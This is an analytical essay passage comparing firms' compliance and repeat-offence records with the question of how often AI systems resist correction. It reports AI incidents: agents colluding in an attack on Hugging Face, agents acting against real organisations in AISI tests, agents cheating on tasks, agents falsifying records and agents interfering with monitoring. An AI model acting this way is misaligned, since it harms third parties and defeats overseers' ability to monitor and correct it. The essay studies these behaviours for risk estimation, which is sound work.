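Repeat offences are easier to count among companies that face criminal charges. *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, by Lund and Sarin, examined federal prosecutions of publicly traded companies between 2001 and 2018. After combining cases about the same misconduct, it counted 348 prosecutions of 272 parent companies. Of these companies, 51, or 18.7 per cent, were prosecuted more than once.

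Most of the companies did not face a second prosecution. But a company first charged in 2017 had only a year to face another charge, so the share eventually charged again must be higher. Prosecutors also miss some repeat offences. If they caught one in three, the detection rate Dyck and colleagues estimated for securities fraud, about 56 per cent of the companies would have reoffended. Prosecutors may catch more offences by companies they already know, in which case that figure is too high.

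A firm that is prosecuted a second time may still have corrected its first violation, because the second case may concern a different offence. In 2012 the bank HSBC admitted helping drug cartels launder money, paid $1.9 billion and agreed to conditions in return for prosecutors deferring criminal charges. It later made similar agreements over fraud in currency trading and, in 2019, over helping American clients evade tax. These later cases do not show that it continued to launder money for the cartels after 2012.

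The case of the Californian utility PG&E is harder to judge. Lund and Sarin's *The Cost of Doing Business* (2020), an earlier draft of their article, begins with the 2010 explosion of a PG&E gas pipeline, which killed eight people. In 2016 a jury convicted the company of several felonies, after prosecutors presented evidence that it had failed to correct known problems with its pipelines and alleged that it had misled investigators. The court fined it $3 million and put it on probation under a corporate monitor. Less than two years after the sentence, its power lines started a wildfire that killed 86 people. The fire may show that the company still managed safety badly, but because it involved a different part of the business, it doesn't necessarily show that the company defied the order about its pipelines.

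Lund and Sarin report that repeat offenders accounted for 7 per cent of prosecutions in 2010, 28 per cent in 2011 and 50 per cent in 2015. They take this as a sign that fines are too small to deter large companies. Repeat offenders paid an average of 0.22 per cent of their assets in penalties, compared with 16.84 per cent for companies prosecuted once. The second average has a standard deviation of 188 per cent, so a few tiny companies with very large fines relative to their assets probably inflate it.

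They note that prosecutions measure enforcement as well as conduct. Large companies have more employees who might break the law, and prosecutors may pursue them more readily because the cases attract attention. Coglianese makes the same point about these data in *Building Better Compliance*. Enforcement could also affect the trend. The number of prosecutions was falling, so the repeat offenders' share could rise without any company relapsing more often if prosecutors dropped a larger share of cases against first offenders than against repeat offenders.

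### Refusing in the open

Some firms openly continue a violation and argue that the law should change. The legal scholars Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry use the term regulatory entrepreneurship for business plans that depend on changing the law. Some of these firms only lobby and break no rules. Others start operating where the law forbids their service or does not clearly allow it, and try to win enough customers to make a ban unpopular. Uber, which offered rides in cities that licensed taxis, is the usual example.

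Some firms openly offer a service that may be illegal while arguing for a new law. This strategy works only if the public knows about the service. Volkswagen did nearly the opposite by hiding its violation. Before regulators order the firm to stop, it may be committing a violation or may just have read the rule differently. If it ignores a binding order, it is resisting correction, however good its argument for a new law.

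These firms are another selected sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often firms openly refuse to comply. The label also leaves out small builders who ignore an order without campaigning to change the law. If a campaign succeeds and the city legalizes the service, the company that refused to stop becomes compliant without having corrected anything, and later statistics will include one fewer violator.

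## What the record implies for other goal-directed agents

The argument from firms to AI systems has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Firms are goal-directed agents in the sense that matters for AI systems.
2. The conduct of firms is evidence about goal-directed agents in general.
3. The compliance record shows how often firms resist correction.
4. That frequency is therefore a sensible starting estimate of how often AI systems will resist correction.

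People who argue from the Volkswagen case usually support the third premise with that case alone instead of a measured frequency. All three premises are open to dispute.

### Whether firms are the right kind of agent

It is fair to doubt that a company has goals of its own, because its staff want different things and head office may not know what a sales manager abroad is doing. The main published discussion of firms as a model for AI is Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022). ("X-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.) Grace describes corporations as clearly goal-directed, although people understand their goals only vaguely and do not assume that the goals are coherent. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, also define the term by behaviour, calling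 a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some objective. They expect people to build such AI systems because people want AI to achieve things for them.

Firms and many AI systems meet this definition, but so does a thermostat, which reliably keeps a room at 20 degrees and never resists being reset. A city water department meets it too, and public bodies break pollution and safety rules about as often as firms do, though they don't pursue profit. The definition is so broad that we can infer little from it about how something that meets it will respond to correction.

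The premise is more useful if it covers only agents that consider their overseer when deciding what to do. Some firms do this, for example by putting idle equipment into use to pass an inspection. Some AI agents do too. In one set of tests in July 2026, many reasoned at length about how an automated scorer would judge their work. Comparing firms with AI systems is reasonable for such agents, though the two may differ in other ways.

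### Grace's argument about corporations

Every firm in the record employs humans and answers to courts, so even a large number of firms is evidence about only one kind of agent. Individual taxpayers respond to monitoring much as firms do, which suggests that the pattern is not limited to companies. But taxpayers are also human, so their behavior doesn't show whether the pattern extends to nonhuman agents.

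Grace uses corporations to argue for less worry about AI, whereas people usually take Volkswagen as a reason for more. She replaced "AI system" with "corporation" in the standard case for expecting an AI catastrophe. In her version, corporations are likely to be goal-directed, because such behaviour is valuable, and their goals are likely to conflict badly with human ones. A company that cares only about revenue might be useful for a while, then harm society once it gains enough influence. Corporations would also take control of the future, either quickly or by gradually accumulating power and resources.

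Grace observes that corporations cause real problems of this kind, but that people don't generally regard them as a threat to humanity's existence. If the argument implies that corporations will cause a catastrophe few people expect, it must be missing something. She anticipates the reply that corporations are different because they consist of humans, who can rein them in, or because they are not smart or coherent enough. In that case, she says, the argument has to include these conditions, so that it applies to AI systems and not to corporations.

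Grace's argument concerns catastrophe, so it does not depend on how often firms comply. The compliance record supports her view that people can keep corporate problems under control, at least for the firms that agencies monitor. It also suggests that much of this control comes from accurate monitoring and penalties. Plants in Gujarat cut their pollution only once the auditors' reports became accurate, and American paper mills reported fewer violations after a fine in their state. Someone who accepts the analogy with corporations should therefore expect AI systems to stay within bounds where somebody is checking, but has less reason to expect it elsewhere.

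Jenner and Treutlein reply that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. A corporation contains relatively few people, who share only some of their values and find it hard to coordinate. Jenner and Treutlein argue that humans will keep building more capable AI systems until some of them could overpower us. They accept that economic competition might also lead to very bad outcomes in the long run, but think AI capabilities are growing much faster.

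This objection matters for base rates as well as for catastrophe. Jenner and Treutlein think the methods developers use to make AI systems behave as intended might work well up to some level of capability and then fail suddenly. If so, a rate measured below that level could be a poor guide to behavior above it, even if researchers had measured it in AI systems rather than firms.

Another reply, *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to using corporations as the comparison. The governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any company. If we expect the greatest AI risks to come from the most powerful systems, we should compare those systems with the most powerful human organisations.

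A firm enters the compliance record only if an agency has legal power over it, so the record mostly describes agents facing a stronger authority. Few of them were strong enough to change the rules, as the Tennessee Valley Authority was when Congress granted it an exemption. Firms' compliance rates are therefore better evidence about AI systems that humans can still inspect, retrain and switch off than about systems that have outgrown human control.

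### Which rate to carry over

The record contains several figures that someone could quote as the rate at which firms resist.

| What firms did | How often | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule on hazardous waste or toxic air pollution | 34% and 49% of facilities in two industries | EPA's random inspections, early 2000s |
| Broke the Acid Rain Program's sulphur dioxide limits | Under 2% of sources | Data on nearly every source |
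| Misled investors | About 10% of large US public companies in an average year | About one fraud in three comes to light |
| Committed a violation for which the agency considered prosecution | About 4% of inspections that found a violation | Norway, where a firm could lose its permit |

The highest rate in the table is about 25 times the lowest. Much of the difference comes from what each figure counts. The rates for hazardous waste and toxic air include accidents and paperwork, so they are weak evidence about agents that resist. The investor figure is the best estimate of concealment in the record, and the Norwegian figure comes closest to measuring defiance of an order, though both are rough.

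The right figure also depends on what we want to know about an AI system. If developers have found a fault and want to know whether the system will let them fix it, the Norwegian figure fits best, because the concern is resistance to correction. If they want to know whether the system is hiding a fault they have not found, the investor figure is a better match, because the concern is evasion like Volkswagen's.

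Every figure also depends on how closely firms were watched and what they stood to lose or gain by breaking the rule. In the simulation by Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, ending the heavier fines for high-priority violators raised the estimated share of plants in that category about 22-fold, although the plants' goals and the total fines stayed the same. So if we apply one of these rates to an AI system, we also have to say which conditions the system would face.

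### Differences that would move the rate

A firm needs people to carry out a deception, and any of them can refuse or tell the regulator. If a scheme needs 20 employees and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing or reporting it, the chance that none of them does is only 36 per cent (0.95²⁰). A single AI system could do the work of all 20, which would remove this check and push the rate of evasion above the rate for firms.

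AI agents could in principle report one another, but they did not do so in the largest incident that outsiders have studied, an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers at METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human or reporting outside the group, and none in which it did so. They also quote one agent that refused to take part. A company in which nobody reported anything would be unusual, since NAVEX's clients receive 1.4 hotline reports a year for every 100 employees.

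A regulator can fine a firm or revoke its licence. An AI system that owns nothing has no money to lose, like the subsidiaries with few assets that some American companies set up for hazardous work. Unless the system's goals give it a reason to avoid retraining or shutdown, the threat of penalties gives it almost no reason to comply. If they do, the threat may deter it, but it also has a reason to resist retraining or shutdown.

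AI developers can retrain a system to change its motives, while an environmental agency can't change a factory manager's. If retraining works reliably, it lowers the rate of evasion below that of firms and makes penalties less important. Jenner and Treutlein doubt that current methods are good enough for this.

The gain from resisting matters as much as the penalty. Grace argues that for most goals, taking over the world is too difficult to be worth considering. She imagines AI systems that try to increase Amazon's market share while staying broadly within the law. Jenner and Treutlein answer that takeover becomes easier as systems become more capable, and that systems will have more to gain from it as people set them harder tasks. A system that achieves something no human has managed has to find a method nobody has tried, and they expect many such methods to involve acquiring resources or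 manipulating people.

In terms of the deterrence condition, Grace thinks the downside of seizing control will remain far greater than the gain for almost any goal, whereas Jenner and Treutlein expect it to become smaller than the gain for some. The firms' record can't show who is right, because no regulated firm has had that option. But it does suggest that lower-stakes violations will be more common when a system cannot complete its task within the rules.

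Copies of one AI model may respond to the same situation in nearly the same way, whereas two firms in the same industry have different managers, so one may cheat while the other complies. Such similarity need not change the average rate of resistance, but it makes it more likely that either almost none of the copies resist or almost all of them do. A fault that developers find in one copy probably exists in the others too, and they can correct it in all of them at once.

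Developers can keep a full log of what an AI system does and sometimes read its reasoning, which no inspector can do with a firm. That should lower the rate of evasion as long as the logs are accurate and somebody reads them. A more capable system may be better at keeping things out of the log, which would raise the rate. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they reviewed contained some falsified records. All the cases they found were small tests, but they note that larger falsifications would have been harder to spot.

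This makes a fall in known cases hard to interpret. Suppose a system hides misconduct in 4 per cent of its tasks and developers detect half of these cases, or 2 per cent of tasks. If a later version hides misconduct in 10 per cent of its tasks and developers detect one case in ten, they will know of misconduct in only 1 per cent. Known misconduct would fall by half even though the newer version misbehaved two and a half times as often.

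### One agent and many

Compliance rates for firms normally cover a firm over a year, while AI developers usually count single tasks. A firm makes thousands of decisions a year, so a moderate yearly rate can correspond to a tiny rate per decision. Suppose 5 per cent of firms start hiding a violation each year. If the risk is the same on each of 250 working days, it is about 0.02 per cent a day. An AI system with the same daily risk that completed 1,000 day-long tasks would do the equivalent of four years' work and have about a 19 per cent chance of hiding a violation at least once (1 − 0.95⁴).

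Even a very low rate of resistance can matter when AI systems perform many tasks. If a system resists correction in 0.1 per cent of its opportunities, we can be 99.9 per cent confident that it won't resist on a particular occasion. But over 1,000 independent opportunities, whether for one system or many with the same rate, the chance of at least one case is 63 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

However, the opportunities may not be independent, particularly when copies of one model face them. The table keeps the average rate at 0.1 per cent and changes only how the 1,000 opportunities are linked.

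| How the copies behave | Chance of at least one case | Cases when it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Each independently | 63% | Usually one or two |
| In groups of 100 that always act alike | 1% | Almost always 100 |
| All alike | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Each row averages one case. If a single case does little damage, the first row is the worst, because at least one case is more likely than not. If 1,000 simultaneous cases could do damage that one could not, the last row may be worse, even though the chance of any case is tiny. Regulators seldom face the situation in the last row, because each firm has its own managers. The nearest equivalent is a shared auditor, such as Arthur Andersen, whose failure affected many companies at once.

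An agency can usually recover from one factory's defiance, so a 4 per cent rate of defiance is tolerable. For a system whose first serious act of resistance could leave people unable to correct it, a rate of 0.1 per cent might be far too high.

### Frequencies measured in AI systems

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models for the British government. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 test runs with seven models. In 10 of them (8.2 per cent), agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and set up some of the tasks incorrectly.

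The rate differed greatly between models. The ten runs comprised 9 of the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21 per cent), 1 of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3 per cent), and none of the 44 with the other five models. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall rate would be about 4 to 14 per cent. Some agents used accounts and material that earlier agents had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent and the true uncertainty is greater.

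In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately contacted one another, and about 700 of them (58 per cent) joined the attack. The agents were taking a test of cyber skills, and many had tasks they could not complete as instructed. About 95 per cent of those involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests. The 700 were 3.5 per cent of the total if it launched 20,000, and a smaller share if it launched more.

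METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also studied agents that AI companies use for their own work, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, 16 per cent of successful runs on the assessment's hardest test tasks, which take humans many hours, involved cheating.

The 16 per cent is a share of successes, so successful cheating could make up a much smaller share of all runs. If 100 of 1,000 runs on a hard task appear to succeed, and 16 of those succeeded by cheating, then agents cheated successfully in 1.6 per cent of runs. That figure leaves out agents that tried to cheat and failed. Harder tasks have fewer honest successes, so the share of successes that come from cheating can rise even if agents cheat no more often.

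Frequencies from ordinary use are much harder to find, because most reports are lists of cases. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Cases* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had disclosed six cases of unexpected behaviour. In October, ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) described agents interfering with an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks. OpenAI said it was assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid being monitored. To turn these cases into a rate, we would need to know how many comparable tasks the agents completed without such behaviour.

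Reports from users have the same problem on a larger scale. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts, without verifying them. A language model classified 3.4 per cent of them as severe and 40.7 per cent as negligible. These are shares of complaints, not of all uses of AI agents, which could number 100,000 or a billion.

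These figures count agents that exceeded their instructions or cheated, usually before anyone had told them to stop. None of them measures resistance to correction as defined here. AISI says it uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying deceptive intent. The distinction between violation and evasion therefore matters as much for AI systems as for firms.

Some of the behaviour in the Hugging Face incident does come closer to evasion. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task but continued, and they often reasoned about how to get past automated checks. Wijk and colleagues found little reasoning about hiding from humans. The incident provides only limited evidence about whether agents accept orders. One agent asked the others whether it should contact an outsider and dropped the idea when another agent objected. When Hugging Face cut off access, two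 of the agents that noticed decided to wait, and a third told the others that its access no longer worked. None of the three seems to have read the cutoff as an instruction to stop.

### Whether the AI cases are selected too

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them (57 per cent), the agents exceeded their remit and took steps to conceal it. That is a share of known incidents, and the list, like the casebook of corporate scandals, includes only agents that misbehaved. METR collected the incidents from companies' published reports, private disclosures and its own tests (*June 2026 progress report*, 2026), so the mix also depends on what companies chose to disclose.

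AISI's count has a denominator, 122 runs, so it is much better evidence than a list of incidents. But AISI wrote an incident report about this evaluation because something had gone wrong in it, and would have been less likely to report on one in which every agent stayed within its instructions. If this were one of ten similar evaluations of 122 runs each, and nothing had happened in the other nine, the overall rate would be 0.8 per cent instead of 8.2. AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour, which should show how unusual this one was.

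The 58 per cent figure for the Hugging Face attack comes from a more heavily selected sample. It is the share that joined among the 1,200 agents that had found the shared message board, usually while looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task. These agents were therefore already in contact with others who were cheating. During the period when the attack grew fastest, over 90 per cent of the 533 active agents joined. This is fairly strong evidence that agents can follow one another once such an attack is under way, but poor evidence of how often one begins.

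Test conditions probably raise these rates above those in ordinary use. AISI says it has no clear sign of similar activity outside tests and cannot say how likely it would be elsewhere. Agents may also have believed that the targets were part of a fictional exercise, and AISI has not yet established to what extent they did. In EPA's terms, these results resemble a hit rate from inspections at sites where inspectors expected violations.

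Other effects push the measured rates down. A system that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere, as Volkswagen's cars did. Researchers also miss some misconduct. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and reports that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in its published capability results, but it would have reported the same thing if a model had successfully hidden its cheating.

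AI developers could measure these rates more easily than EPA could measure compliance, because they can give a system the same task thousands of times and sample at random from records of ordinary use. Reviewers would need about 3,000 random checks with no cases to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, provided they can recognise a case. The checks would also have to cover the behaviour in question. To measure resistance to correction, for example, someone would have to tell the system to stop, or to accept a change, and record what it did.

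### How much weight the firms' rate deserves

A starting estimate matters less as direct evidence accumulates, and how quickly depends on how similar we think firms and AI systems are. We can express this by treating the firms' rate as if it came from a certain number of earlier observations of AI systems. For example, a rate of 4 per cent with a weight of 25 observations counts as 1 case in 25.

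Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer randomly samples 3,000 occasions on which people told its system to stop, and finds that the system refused on 6 of them, or 0.2 per cent. Adding these to the starting estimate of 1 case in 25 gives 7 in 3,025, or 0.23 per cent. If we think firms and AI systems are very similar and give the firms' rate a weight of 1,000 observations, it adds 40 cases, and the combined estimate is 46 in 4,000, or 1.15 per cent.

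The differences between firms and AI systems are a good reason to give the firms' compliance rate only a small weight when predicting how an AI system will behave. Some of these differences raise the rate and others lower it, and nobody has measured by how much. The weight should be smaller still if the firms expected an inspector to return and nobody checks the AI system's work. The 3,000 occasions would be just as weak a guide if the system could tell it was being tested.
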